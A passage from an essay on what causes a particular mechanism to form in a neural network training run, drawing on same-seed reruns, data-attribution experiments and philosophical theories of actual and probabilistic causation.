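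These tests concern the average over seeds, and a singular claim about one pair of runs doesn't need them. Since the runs were deterministic, the altered row caused any difference between a run and its twin after step 200. Statistical significance matters only for whether other seeds would show the same difference.

The altered row had lasting consequences. At the end of training, the distance between an altered run's weights and its twin's was, on average, 44% of the distance between the weights of two twins with different seeds. Most of this distance built up long after the altered step. It was tiny after 50 steps but had reached 92% of its final value by the middle of training.

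Yet the models probably did not work very differently. To compare two networks, Speck and Shepard moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how much the loss rose along the way. This rise, called a *loss barrier*, tends to be low if training led both networks to the same region of good solutions. It averaged 0.15 between an altered run and its twin, compared with 4.93 between twins with different seeds.

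Whether the altered row made a difference depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. The exact final weights depended on that row in all 24 altered runs, and presumably on nearly every other row too. The row's effect on how well the model predicts the passage was clear after 50 steps and undetectable at the end. A mechanism is a coarser outcome than an exact set of weights, so a claim about what produced M can be worth making. Speck and Shepard didn't look for particular mechanisms, and a similar experiment on run 17 would require inspecting both networks for M.

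Their experiment also measures the effect of replacing a row rather than deleting it, and covers one model size and one point in training. An alteration earlier in training might have had a much larger effect.

### Small changes that grow

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how the timing of a change affects its consequences. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, made a copy, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both networks on identical batches. At the start of training, changing a single weight created a large loss barrier between the finished networks. The same changes created much smaller barriers if they came just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes had any effect on the barrier.

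Two networks can be far apart merely because they have the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match as closely as possible, and the barriers didn't fall, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Wider, shallower networks and a more gradual increase in the learning rate reduced training's sensitivity but didn't eliminate it. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although on some tasks language models became less stable with more pretraining.

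In the GPT-2 experiment, the altered row came about 2% of the way through training, so the most sensitive period may already have passed. This would fit with the low barriers, although the two experiments used very different networks.

If a run is this sensitive, but-for dependence is easy to find and doesn't explain much. Suppose almost any change to run 17's first batch would have led to N. Then M depended on every example in that batch, and perhaps on the last digit of many initial weights. These singular claims would all be true, but none would show that an example mattered because of what it contained.

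An experimenter can check for this by making trivial changes at the same step, such as replacing an example with another of the same kind. If run 17 keeps M after 20 such changes and loses it only when the suspected example is missing, the content of the example probably mattered. The random characters in the GPT-2 experiment were a similar check. They moved the final weights about as far as the two prose passages did, so the size of the movement depended little on the passage's content.

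Comparisons between whole recipes are especially prone to this problem, because A and B usually differ from the first step, when training is most sensitive. Even if both runs start from the same weights, we may then be able to infer very little about how their outcomes are related.

The table for the 100 seeds looks like a case of this. If the outcomes under A and B were independent, we would expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of seeds to have M only under A, 16% under both, 4% only under B and 16% under neither. The actual numbers are 65, 15, 5 and 15. Run 17's rerun still gives the right answer for run 17, but slightly different initial weights could easily have given another.

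### When the same seed gives a different run

A rerun answers the question about run 17 only if recipe A would have given M again. This isn't guaranteed, because a seed fixes the random draws but not necessarily the order of the calculations.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware also give identical results. Different chips split up the same long sum differently, which changes the rounding. The random draws may also differ, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple one can produce three different sequences of numbers from the same seed.

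According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, say that runs can be repeatable on one platform with one version of the software, but they don't guarantee identical results on other types of chip or in other versions. If someone trains run 17 on one machine and its recipe B partner on another, the results may differ for reasons other than the recipe.

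Repeats can differ even on a single device. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained networks to choose shares on the Taiwanese stock market. Five runs with the same seed and settings ended with test returns from 83 percentage points below the benchmark to 307 points above it. The runs started from identical weights, but the software could change the order of the arithmetic. Fixing that order would make runs repeatable but slower.

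In that situation, a difference between run 17 and its recipe B partner might have appeared even if both had used recipe A. The problem wouldn't be visible in the paired table, because if each rerun were effectively a fresh draw, the expected counts would be the 64, 16, 4 and 16 calculated above, almost the same as those in the table.

The remedy is to repeat run 17 unchanged before trying recipe B. If the repeat ends with exactly the same weights, one run with B is enough, provided that run is repeatable too. If some repeats have M and others N, there may be no single fact about what run 17 would have done under B, and the experimenter can only estimate how often it would have had M.

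The problem can be avoided even across different machines. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with over a billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every sum. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps so that others can replay any step and check that the result matches to the last bit. The checkpoints would also let someone return to a point in the run, change one thing and continue, although repeating the rest of training could still take a lot of computation.

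### What "same seed" means after a deletion

Even on perfectly repeatable hardware, "the same run without this example" can mean several things. The seed usually determines how the program shuffles the dataset. If the dataset is one example shorter, the same seed can produce a completely different order.

Language models add a further complication, because researchers often join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length. Donaghy and colleagues, for instance, cut theirs into windows of 4,097 tokens. Deleting a 300-token document from such a stream would shift all the later text 300 tokens earlier. Every later window would begin and end at a different place in the text, which would change every later batch.

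A rerun of this kind has the same seed as run 17 but differs from it in most batches. If the new network has N, the reason may be the deletion of the document or the new arrangement of the other documents. Because training can be so sensitive, the second explanation is a serious possibility.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by keeping the example in its place and setting its weight to zero, so the batches stay the same. The altered batch then has one fewer effective example, but this is a much smaller change than reshuffling everything. Speck and Shepard keep the batch full by replacing the row with another, so their results are relative to the replacement text.

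Changes to the recipe can also make a counterfactual about run 17 unclear. If recipe B has wider layers than recipe A, the two networks can't start from the same weights, because they have different numbers of weights. Initializing the extra weights may also use up random numbers that would otherwise have determined the data order. Separate seeds for the weights and the data order would keep the order the same, but run 17 would still have no exact counterpart under recipe B. The counterfactual is much clearer when A and B differ in something like weight decay, which leaves the initial weights and the batches unchanged.

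### Models that generate their own training data

Keeping the later data fixed is harder in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it has just generated. If the experimenter removes one answer, the next update changes, and the model may give different answers for the rest of training. Fixing the random numbers doesn't prevent this, because the answers also depend on the model's weights.

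The experimenter therefore has to choose whether to let the later answers change in the rerun or replay the original ones. If they can change, the rerun measures the full effect of removing the answer, including its effect on the data the model generates afterward. Replaying the original answers isolates the direct effect, but the model then learns from answers it might no longer have given. Letting the answers change is the natural choice when the question is whether M would have appeared in this run.

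*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can find the answers responsible for a behaviour in this kind of training. Nautiyal taught a small language model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He first showed the model ten examples of the association, then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for some of the answers containing QZXBT. Because he had planted the cause, he knew which answers an attribution method ought to find.

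In an earlier, closely matched set-up, removing the answers that had earned the bonus and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers, chosen at random, made no difference with any seed. This is good evidence that the rewarded answers, taken together, strengthened the behaviour in those runs. It doesn't show which individual answers mattered. With the first seed, the behaviour also still appeared on about 65% of the prompts after the rewarded answers were removed, which Nautiyal attributes to the ten initial examples.

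Attribution methods that avoid retraining did much worse. They seemed to identify the right training steps far more often than chance, but ranking the steps by the size of the update, which uses no information about the behaviour, did as well or better with two of the three seeds. The training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt and learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with bonuses tended to have larger updates whatever the bonus was for.

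Nautiyal then tried to separate individual answers with the behaviour from those without it, after correcting for fluency. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 with the three seeds. When he generated new answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. Nautiyal concludes that a single run can't show whether such a method works.

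A more basic obstacle to using these scores for a singular claim is that the training logs didn't contain the text of the original answers, so Nautiyal had to score new answers that the model generated at a saved checkpoint. Since the model had never trained on the new answers, they can't have caused its behaviour. To find out which answers did, someone would have to save the original answers during training, then retrain the model without some of them.

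## When the mechanism would have appeared anyway

Suppose run 17 trained on two collections of examples, one from a textbook and one from a web forum, and either alone would have given the network M. If the experimenter repeats the run without the textbook examples, M still appears, and the same happens without the forum examples. By the but-for test, M depended on neither collection. But if the experimenter removes both, the network develops N instead, so the data contributed to M.

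This can happen in two ways. In *symmetric overdetermination*, both causes act fully. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, gives the example of two soldiers whose bullets pierce a prisoner's heart at the same moment. In *preemption*, which was also a problem for Eells's trajectories, one cause brings about the effect, so the backup doesn't. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, but most people would still say that Suzy's throw broke it and Billy's didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone agrees that the preempting cause is a genuine cause, although Beckers and Vennekens dissent.

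### Structural equations and actual causes

An *actual cause* is an event that brought about an outcome in one case, even if a backup would otherwise have done so. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition, which Halpern later simplified in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The definition uses *structural equations*, which describe how each variable's value depends on the others.

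Let T be 1 if the training data include the textbook and 0 if they don't, and let F do the same for the forum. Let M be 1 if the finished network has M. Then

M = max(T, F),

which is 1 unless both collections are missing. To work out what would have happened without the textbook, we set T to 0, leave the rest alone and recalculate. Background facts such as the seed stay as they were. A same-seed rerun does the same thing with a real network.

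Now let X = x be the suspected cause, which may combine several events, and let E be the outcome. By Halpern's definition, X = x is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and E both actually happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E. In words, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, E would not have happened.
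3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The set W can be empty, and then the second condition is just the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

In run 17, T and F are both 1. Setting T to 0 leaves M at 1, whether or not we hold F fixed, so the textbook fails the second condition. The forum fails it for the same reason. But setting both to 0 changes M to 0, and neither change is enough alone, so the two collections together are an actual cause. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

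If M had needed both collections, the equation would have been M = min(T, F), and each would have been a full cause. Halpern thinks his definition's ability to distinguish the two situations is arguably an advantage. The earlier versions let the variables in W take values they didn't actually have. We could then suppose the forum was absent, and each collection would count as a full cause even when either alone was enough.

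### Which collection got there first

Suppose instead that run 17 used the textbook for the first half of training and the forum for the second half, and that M was complete by the halfway checkpoint. Training on the forum could have produced M, but it began only after M had formed.

The reruns again produce M with either collection or both, and N with neither. The equation M = max(T, F) still predicts all four outcomes. If we use only that equation, the textbook and the forum are again equal parts of a cause, which seems wrong.

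The solution is to add variables for what happened during the run. Let G be 1 if the textbook gives the network M, and let H be 1 if the forum does. Then

G = T

H = min(F, 1 − G)

M = max(G, H).

The middle equation means that the forum installs M only if the forum is in the data and the textbook hasn't already installed M. In run 17, G is 1 and H is 0.

We test the textbook by holding H at its actual value of 0 and setting T to 0. Then G is 0, so M is 0, and the textbook is an actual cause. Removing the forum doesn't change M, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The two collections together no longer count as a cause, because the textbook meets the conditions alone, so the forum is neither a cause nor part of one.

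An experimenter who records only the final mechanism can't distinguish these situations, no matter how many times they rerun the training. Saved checkpoints might help if the two collections were mixed together throughout training, because the experimenter could compare when M appears. Suppose it appears at step 3,000 with the textbook alone and at step 9,000 with the forum alone. If it also appeared at step 3,000 in run 17, the forum was probably just a backup. If it appeared at step 2,000, both collections probably contributed.

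In the second case, "M by step 2,000" does depend on each collection, so the but-for test works again for this more precise outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether changing the time of an event counts as causing it. Hitchcock describes heavy April rains that prevent a forest fire in May but leave the forest to burn in June. Jonathan Bennett denied that the rains caused the fire, since they only delayed it, while L. A. Paul argued that anything that affects an event's timing is a cause of it. For training, we can easily state whether we mean M at the end or M by a certain step.

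The test of the textbook also involves imagining a strange run in which the textbook is missing and the forum still fails to install M. Researchers can sometimes arrange interventions of this kind. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) introduces *clamping*, which fixes part of a circuit throughout training so that researchers can watch how the rest develops. In a toy model with three parts, fixing two in their correct final form showed more clearly how the third developed than measuring it during ordinary training did.

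*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses a whole behaviour instead. Language models learn to continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it the first time. The researchers suppressed this copying throughout training by leaving selected parts of the text out of the loss, so that they could study how more abstract learning from the prompt emerges. A similar method could keep the forum from installing M. But changing the loss may affect other things the network learns, so it's a less precise intervention than setting H to 0 in an equation.

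### Redundant data in real training runs

Linguists have tested whether language models need particular evidence by removing it from their training data. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every phrase they could detect like "a beautiful five days", where "a" unusually comes before a plural noun. Models trained on the remaining text recognized the construction less well than models trained on all of it, but still scored 40.75 points above chance. Misra and Mahowald conclude that the models learned it from other, probably related, constructions.

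*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested the other source. It used influence functions, a data attribution method, to find sentences that seemed to help the model learn a grammatical rule without being direct examples of it. The researchers removed those sentences and retrained from the same initial weights with the same data order. Across 15 grammatical phenomena, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points. Removing the indirect evidence for a different phenomenon lowered it by a median of only 0.3 points, so the loss wasn't just due to having less data.

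Removing the indirect sentences made a difference even though the direct ones were still there, so the two kinds of evidence weren't fully redundant. The paper also notes that when Patil and colleagues removed all the direct evidence in 2024, the effects were generally modest. These results suggest that the models rely on both sources but can partly replace direct evidence with indirect evidence.

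*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) found something similar. English speakers can say "gave the boy a book" or "gave a book to the boy", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. When the researchers balanced the training data so that these sentences no longer showed this tendency, the models' preference for putting the shorter phrase first fell by about half, from 0.174 to 0.081 on the study's scale. Removing these sentences altogether also weakened the preference but didn't eliminate it.

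Indirect evidence isn't always enough, though. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models learned from direct evidence, such as sentences of the form "[name] loves herself", but failed to generalize from indirect evidence.

These are graded scores, so they don't fit the equation M = max(T, F) very well. A preference that halves when one source disappears is more like a sum of two contributions. Clear overdetermination requires an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and sources that are each enough to produce it alone. These studies also measured behaviour, so a model that kept its score after losing one source might have been using a different mechanism.

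Circuits can also compete with each other. A network trained on many small tasks can either memorize them in its weights or learn to infer each one from examples in the prompt. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the second solution prevails if its circuit becomes useful before the network has memorized the training tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions 2022 work on simplified networks, in which pathways compete to reduce the loss and the fastest one wins.

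Whether this is preemption depends on how we describe the outcome. It is preemption if the outcome is that the network does well on its training tasks, because the losing circuit was then a backup. If we instead describe the outcome as the network using the prompt, the losing circuit was a rival, and the but-for test can identify whatever made the other circuit prevail.

### Adding chance

Halpern's definition assumes that the equations determine every outcome. That suits a run that repeats exactly, but some runs don't repeat even with the same seed, and sometimes we want to treat the later random draws as undetermined. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) replaces "the outcome would not have happened" with "the outcome would have been less likely".

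He illustrates the problem with two gangsters. Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief. Sonny has a 0.9 chance of firing and, if he fires, a 0.5 chance of killing him. A rival, Barzini, has given Turk the same order. Turk gets an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't fire, but he then has a 0.9 chance of firing and a 0.9 chance of killing the chief if he does. With Corleone's order, the chief's chance of dying is

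0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531.

Without Corleone's order, the chance of the chief's death is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Sonny fires and kills the chief, so Corleone's order caused the death even though it made the death less likely. Barzini's order did not cause the death, although it raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.531.

Fenton-Glynn keeps the first and third conditions much as they were and changes the second. He starts from the original Halpern-Pearl definition, so the variables in W can take values w′ that they didn't actually have. The cause must raise the probability of the outcome with W set to w′:

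P(E | do(X = x, W = w′)) > P(E | do(X = x′, W = w′)).

Here "do" means setting the variables from outside. The left side must also stay above the right side if we set any of the remaining variables, such as the steps between cause and outcome, to their actual values.

If we hold fixed that Turk didn't fire, Corleone's order raises the probability of death from about 0 to 0.45, so it is a cause. Barzini's order raises that probability only if Sonny doesn't fire. But if we suppose that Sonny doesn't fire and also hold fixed the actual fact that Turk never fired, Barzini's order no longer raises the probability, so it isn't a cause.

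The same reasoning applies to the batch that Eells's theory failed to count as a cause, the one that replaced a slow, reliable way of forming M with a faster but riskier one. If we hold the slow process inactive, as it actually was after that batch, the batch raises the probability of M from close to 0 to 0.7. By Fenton-Glynn's definition, the batch was therefore an actual cause of M, which seems right if the fast process produced M.

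The definition also covers causes that were certain to happen, such as a scheduled cut in the learning rate. The cut passes the test if M is more likely when someone imposes the cut than when someone prevents it.

The answer is less clear when two chancy causes both act. Hitchcock compares two ways of sharing a lottery prize. Maria and Lucinda each buy a ticket and agree to split any winnings. Maria's ticket wins, so her dollar bought the prize. Desmond and James put their dollars together for two tickets in both names, and one of the tickets wins. There is no fact about whose dollar bought the winning ticket. David Lewis and Paul Humphreys think chancy causes work in the second way, by adding to a shared probability, after which the outcome is a matter of luck.

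Training on mixed batches looks more like the second lottery. If every batch contains textbook and forum examples, each update combines their effects on the same weights. The only causal claim to make may then be that both collections raised the probability of M. If the collections came in separate batches and one batch made M almost certain, there would be more reason to credit one of the collections.

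### Was it the recipe or the seed?

Suppose run 17's seed produces N under recipe B. M then depended on the recipe. But seed 23 produces N under recipe A, so M also depended on run 17's seed. The recipe and the seed are both actual causes of M, just as a match and oxygen are both causes of a fire, so neither can be singled out as the one that really produced it.

The two claims use different contrasts. "The seed produced M in run 17" is ambiguous until someone names another seed to compare it with. Of the other 99 seeds the experimenter tried with recipe A, 20 gave N and 79 gave M, so seed 17 made a difference only in comparison with the 20 that gave N. "Recipe A rather than B, with this seed" avoids this ambiguity because it specifies a single alternative run.

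Still, people often want to single out one cause and treat the rest as background. John Stuart Mill asked what could justify this, apart from our own interests. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tries to answer him. Geneticists say that a gene causes differences in eye colour among fruit flies, although the flies also need countless other molecules to have eyes at all. Waters argues that the other molecules could have made a difference too, but only the gene actually varied in the laboratory population, and its variation fully accounted for the differences in colour. He calls such a cause the *actual difference maker*.

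The 100 recipe A networks were trained identically except for the seed, so the seed is the actual difference maker between the 80 with M and the 20 with N. If the population is just run 17 and its same-seed partner trained with B, the recipe is the actual difference maker.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, argues that this doesn't show that one cause is objectively more important than the others. Waters accepts that our interests determine which population we study, but says this only specifies the effect we want to explain. Northcott replies that it also helps to specify the cause. By choosing flies that differ in one gene and all have a certain protein, a biologist has already excluded the protein from consideration.

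*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues, in reply to related criticism, that Waters allows natural populations as well as laboratory ones, so actual difference makers aren't just products of experimental design. This helps biologists, who can study wild flies, but it doesn't help much with neural networks, since someone chose the recipe and the number of seeds for every population of runs. Northcott's objection therefore seems right for training. Once the population is fixed, it is an objective fact that the seed made the difference, but someone who trains 100 networks with one recipe has ensured in advance that the recipe can't make a difference among them.

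### How much depends on the choice of variables

Some seeds give M under both recipes. If run 17's seed had been one of them, would it be true that recipe A produced M?

Halpern discusses a similar case, due to Ned Hall. An engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch isn't a cause of its arrival. If separate variables record whether the train went left and whether it went right, flipping the switch is a cause, because we can hold fixed that the train didn't go left and imagine that the engineer never flipped the switch, in which case the train doesn't arrive.

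Recipes A and B might lead to the mechanism M by different routes. Whether recipe A is an actual cause of M would then depend on how someone chose to represent those routes.

Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a full cause. In the overdetermination case, we could add three variables for whether M came from the textbook alone, from the forum alone or from both. If we hold the first two at 0 and remove either collection, M disappears, so each collection is now an actual cause. Halpern regards this as a feature of his definition. Including those variables shows that we care how M came about, and each collection was part of that process.

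A stricter reply limits which models are acceptable. Fenton-Glynn reports that Hitchcock requires a model to imply nothing false about what would have happened otherwise. Experimenters can check this by rerunning the training. Some philosophers say that something is a cause outright if it is a cause in at least one acceptable model. This gives the right answer about the textbook and the forum, since the model with the mid-run variables is acceptable. Unfortunately, the model with two track variables seems equally accurate, so flipping the switch would count as a cause too.

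Halpern answers the railway case by excluding some imaginary situations as too abnormal to consider. A train that doesn't go left when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what actually happened. But his verdict about the textbook relies on an equally abnormal situation, in which the forum is in the data, nothing has installed M already, and the forum still fails to install it. If we take the forum's presence for granted, the equations for the two cases have the same form, so judging them differently requires something beyond the equations and this simple appeal to normality.

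Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations," and he proposed adding information about what normally happens. Suppose an experimenter installs a filter that removes any examples that would lead to N, but the data contain none, and the network develops M. By the 2015 definition, the filter isn't a cause of M by itself, but it is part of a cause that also includes the absence of bad examples. This mirrors Halpern's case of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. If we regard bad examples as abnormal, a rule that excludes abnormal situations could mean that the filter isn't even part of a cause.

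One way to decide what is normal is by frequency, which researchers could measure by checking how often such datasets contain bad examples. They would still have to choose which datasets to count. Fenton-Glynn leaves normality out of his definition, partly because some philosophers doubt that the problem cases require it.

### Whether there is a single fact to find

In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock suggests that these disputes are hard to settle because they have no single right answer. He divides theories of causation into two stages. The first establishes basic facts, such as what would have happened otherwise and which processes connect which events. The second uses those facts to define *the* causal relation. He thinks the second stage is futile, since there are many causal relations and different ones matter for different purposes.

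One of Hitchcock's examples involves two assassins, Captain and Assistant. Captain shouts "fire!" and Assistant shoots, but the victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock's colleagues disagreed about whether the order caused the victim to survive, and some changed their minds when they heard the details in a different sequence. Nobody disputed the basic facts. Without the order, Assistant would not have shot, and the victim would have survived without needing to duck. Hitchcock argues that these facts are enough to explain the survival, decide what to do and assign praise, which Captain obviously doesn't deserve.

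He says the same about the two soldiers. The prisoner would still have died if only one of them had held his fire, but would have lived if both had. Calling each shot a cause, or refusing to, adds nothing to these two facts.

An obvious objection is that people agree about some cases. Almost everyone blames Suzy's rock for the broken bottle, and a theory that couldn't distinguish it from Billy's would be missing something. Hitchcock can accept this, because he can count it among the basic facts that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. He also isn't saying that causation is subjective, since whether M would have appeared without the textbook is as objective on his view as on anyone else's.

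For run 17, Hitchcock's view seems largely right. If M were dangerous, someone who wanted to train a network without it would need to know that both collections must be removed. The reruns show this whether or not the forum counts as a cause. Halpern's definition is still useful because it shows which facts the reruns leave out, especially what had happened by the halfway checkpoint. A researcher who has that record can reasonably write that the textbook produced M in run 17, as long as they add that the forum would have produced it anyway.

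## What each claim implies about the other

Researchers often lack the reruns or checkpoints that would show what happened in a particular run. They may have only the two tallies, 80 for recipe A and 20 for recipe B, and want to know what produced M in run 17. In other cases, they may know the cause in run 17 and want to know what the recipe tends to do.

In a passage that Hitchcock quotes, Eells argues that we can infer "very little (if anything)" about singular causes from general claims, and no more about general causes from singular claims.

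### The boulder and the plant

The argument relies on two stories with the same probabilities. In the first, by I. J. Good, Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff onto Sherlock Holmes. He has aimed it carefully, so it has a 0.9 chance of killing Holmes. Watson pushes it first. He can't see Holmes and so can't aim to miss, but he reasons that a random push is safer than Moriarty's. His push cuts the risk to 0.1, but the boulder still kills Holmes.

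In the second, by Nancy Cartwright, a gardener sprays a poison oak with a defoliant that kills 90% of the plants it touches. The spray lowers the plant's chance of surviving the month from 0.9 to 0.1, but the plant survives.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Pushes like Watson's lower the probability of death from 0.9 to 0.1, so in general they prevent deaths.
2. Watson's push nevertheless caused Holmes's death.
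3. So a singular causal claim can be true even when the general claim runs the opposite way.
4. Spraying lowers the probability of survival from 0.9 to 0.1, the same change as in the boulder story.
5. But the spraying did not cause this plant to survive.
6. So the probabilities in the general claim don't determine whether the singular claim is true.

The boulder example is a counterexample to a simple theory on which David's smoking caused his cancer if he smoked, he got cancer, and smoking causes cancer. On that theory, Watson's push can't have caused Holmes's death. The plant example rules out any replacement theory that uses only the same two probabilities.

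A general claim can also fail to imply the singular one when the cause does raise the probability of the effect in the particular case. Sober, in his half of Sober and Papineau's paper, imagines that smoking raised Harry's risk of a heart attack and that Harry then had one. Something else may still have caused it.

Among the large models in the example, M has a probability of 0.5 under recipe A and 0.6 under recipe B, so A makes M less likely. Suppose run 301, a large network trained with A, has M. If rerunning it with the same seed and recipe B gives N, then M depended on A in this run even though A makes M rarer on average, as in the case of Holmes's death. If the rerun gives M, the run is more like the case of the plant, which survived a treatment that did nothing to help it.

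### Following the process from cause to effect

Hitchcock reports that in 1985 Sober concluded from such cases that probabilities are right for general claims, but that singular claims need something like Wesley Salmon's theory of causal processes. On this view, Watson's push caused the death because a physical process, the falling boulder, connects the two.

But a physical process, the plant itself, also connects the spraying with the living plant a month later. Sober sees a similar problem for energy-transfer theories. The defoliant transfers energy to the plant, just as a squirrel that kicks a golf ball into the hole transfers energy to the ball.

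To apply the theory to a training run, researchers would trace the weight updates from a suspected cause to M. But every batch changes the weights, and every later update starts from the changed weights. An unbroken process therefore connects every batch in run 17 to the finished network, including those that made M less likely or made no difference.

Glennan (2011), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, discusses another of Hitchcock's examples. A pool player chalks the cue, and a smudge of chalk passes from the cue to the white ball and on to the eight ball, which drops into a pocket. The process is continuous, but the smudge has nothing to do with why the ball went in. We can learn what led to what by tracing a process, but we also need to know which of its features mattered.

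Eells's probability trajectories can distinguish the boulder from the plant, but only with added details, such as which way the boulder first teetered.

### The same conflict within one level

Hitchcock thinks people who argue for two kinds of causation misdiagnose the problem. We can say that Watson's push caused Holmes to die or, just as naturally, that Holmes died despite the push. These claims also seem to conflict, and both are about a single death, so distinguishing singular from general causation can't reconcile them.

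His solution, as with the sliced golf ball, is to state what the push is compared with. Watson's push made death more likely than if nobody had pushed the boulder, but less likely than if Moriarty had. Both comparisons hold for this particular push and for pushes of that kind. The original claims seemed to conflict because the general one compared Watson's push with Moriarty's, while the singular one compared it with no push.

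The plant seems different because the story includes no alternative in which it would almost certainly have died. Hitchcock adds one by supposing that the gardener was choosing between this defoliant and a more expensive one that kills 99% of plants. It then sounds right to say that using the *90% effective* spray caused the plant to survive.

Two papers about the same training recipe can seem to contradict each other because they compare it with different recipes. One might report that recipe A suppresses M, and another that recipe A produced M in a particular network. If the first compares A with B and the second compares A with a recipe that never gives M, the two claims are consistent. A pointless dispute could be avoided if both papers named the recipe they compared A with.

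But some conflicts remain even when both claims use the same contrast. For run 301, both can compare recipe A with recipe B. Across large models, A produces M less often than B does, yet with this run's seed, switching from B to A produces M instead of N. The general claim averages over seeds, while the singular claim holds the seed fixed.

Hitchcock's account also makes some singular claims too easy to establish. On his view, "recipe A, rather than B, caused M in run 17" conveys that run 17 used A, that it has M, and that A made M more probable than B would have. If the probabilities are averages over seeds, all 80 recipe A networks with M meet these conditions, but 15 of them would also have had M under B. Hitchcock acknowledges that probabilities capture only one part of the ordinary idea of causation, which also includes counterfactuals and physical processes. For a claim about a single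 network, the counterfactual is usually what matters.

### When individuals share a probability

If singular and general claims both describe probabilities, we can use Hitchcock's coin example to see how the two sets of probabilities are related. A full model of many flips contains the probability of tails on the eighth flip, on the ninth and so on, but no probability of tails in general. However, if every flip has the same probability of tails, we can drop the numbering and speak of "the probability of tails". This simpler statement also gives information about each flip.

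Hitchcock treats smokers in the same way. David and Mary each have some probability of lung cancer for each amount they might smoke. If they are alike in every other relevant respect, these probabilities must be the same for both. Hitchcock calls this a probabilistic version of the principle that nature is uniform. When it holds, "smoking causes lung cancer" summarizes facts about David, Mary and everyone like them. Smoking might still have caused David's cancer even if the principle failed badly and there were no general fact to state. He concludes that singular causation doesn't depend on general causation.

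For training, the condition is that any two runs with the same recipe and the same background context have the same probability of M before anyone draws their seeds. Drawing seeds at random largely ensures this. The condition could still fail if half the runs used a different version of the software, the version affected M, and nobody counted it as part of the context.

Uniformity is a much weaker condition than Eells's unanimity rule. The small and large models violate unanimity, but they satisfy uniformity as long as the probability of M under each recipe doesn't vary among the small models or among the large ones.

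### Singular mechanisms first

On Glennan's view, a mechanism is a particular system of parts that interact at a particular place and time. He holds that a general causal claim is true because particular mechanisms behave as it describes, or would if the occasion arose. This reverses the order that the simple theory assumed.

He gives the example of butter. Heating butter melts it, but butter has no single melting point, because different samples contain different mixtures of fats. The general claim that heating melts butter is true because of what heat does to the fats in each sample.

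If Glennan is right, "recipe A tends to produce M" is true because of what happens inside individual runs. The rate of 0.8 might combine several routes to M, and a researcher would have to look inside the runs to find out. The rate would still be a fact about the recipe, but it wouldn't explain why any one network has M.

Singular causes can be hard to identify, even if we treat them as more basic than general ones. Glennan considers Alf, who had a heart attack and died. Heart attacks can lead to death by a known mechanism, so Alf's is an obvious candidate for the cause. But if Alf also had sepsis that was already causing several organs to fail, the heart attack may have made no difference. Likewise, a known route from recipe A to M makes A a candidate cause in run 17, but only evidence from run 17 itself can show that A made the difference there.

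Glennan admits that his argument isn't decisive for the most basic interactions, which have no deeper mechanism. General laws might govern these, and then the laws would come first after all. Training has something like such a law, since the same optimizer computes every update in all 100 runs. A defender of laws could describe run 17 as one application of the optimizer's update rule. Glennan could reply that the rule does nothing until a chip carries it out. No experiment on networks seems able to settle this, and neither answer changes what a researcher can infer from the tallies.

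### General strength as evidence

Although Sober treats singular and general causation as distinct, he thinks that general causation is evidence for singular causation. Under his *Connecting Principle*, when a cause and its effect have both occurred, the support for the claim that the first produced the second equals the strength of the general causal relation. Strength is again the average difference in probability, on a scale from −1 to 1.

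Recipe A's strength is 0.6 among small models and 0.25 in an equal mixture of small and large models. Sober says to use the narrowest population that fits everything known about the case. Run 17 is a small model, so the support is 0.6.

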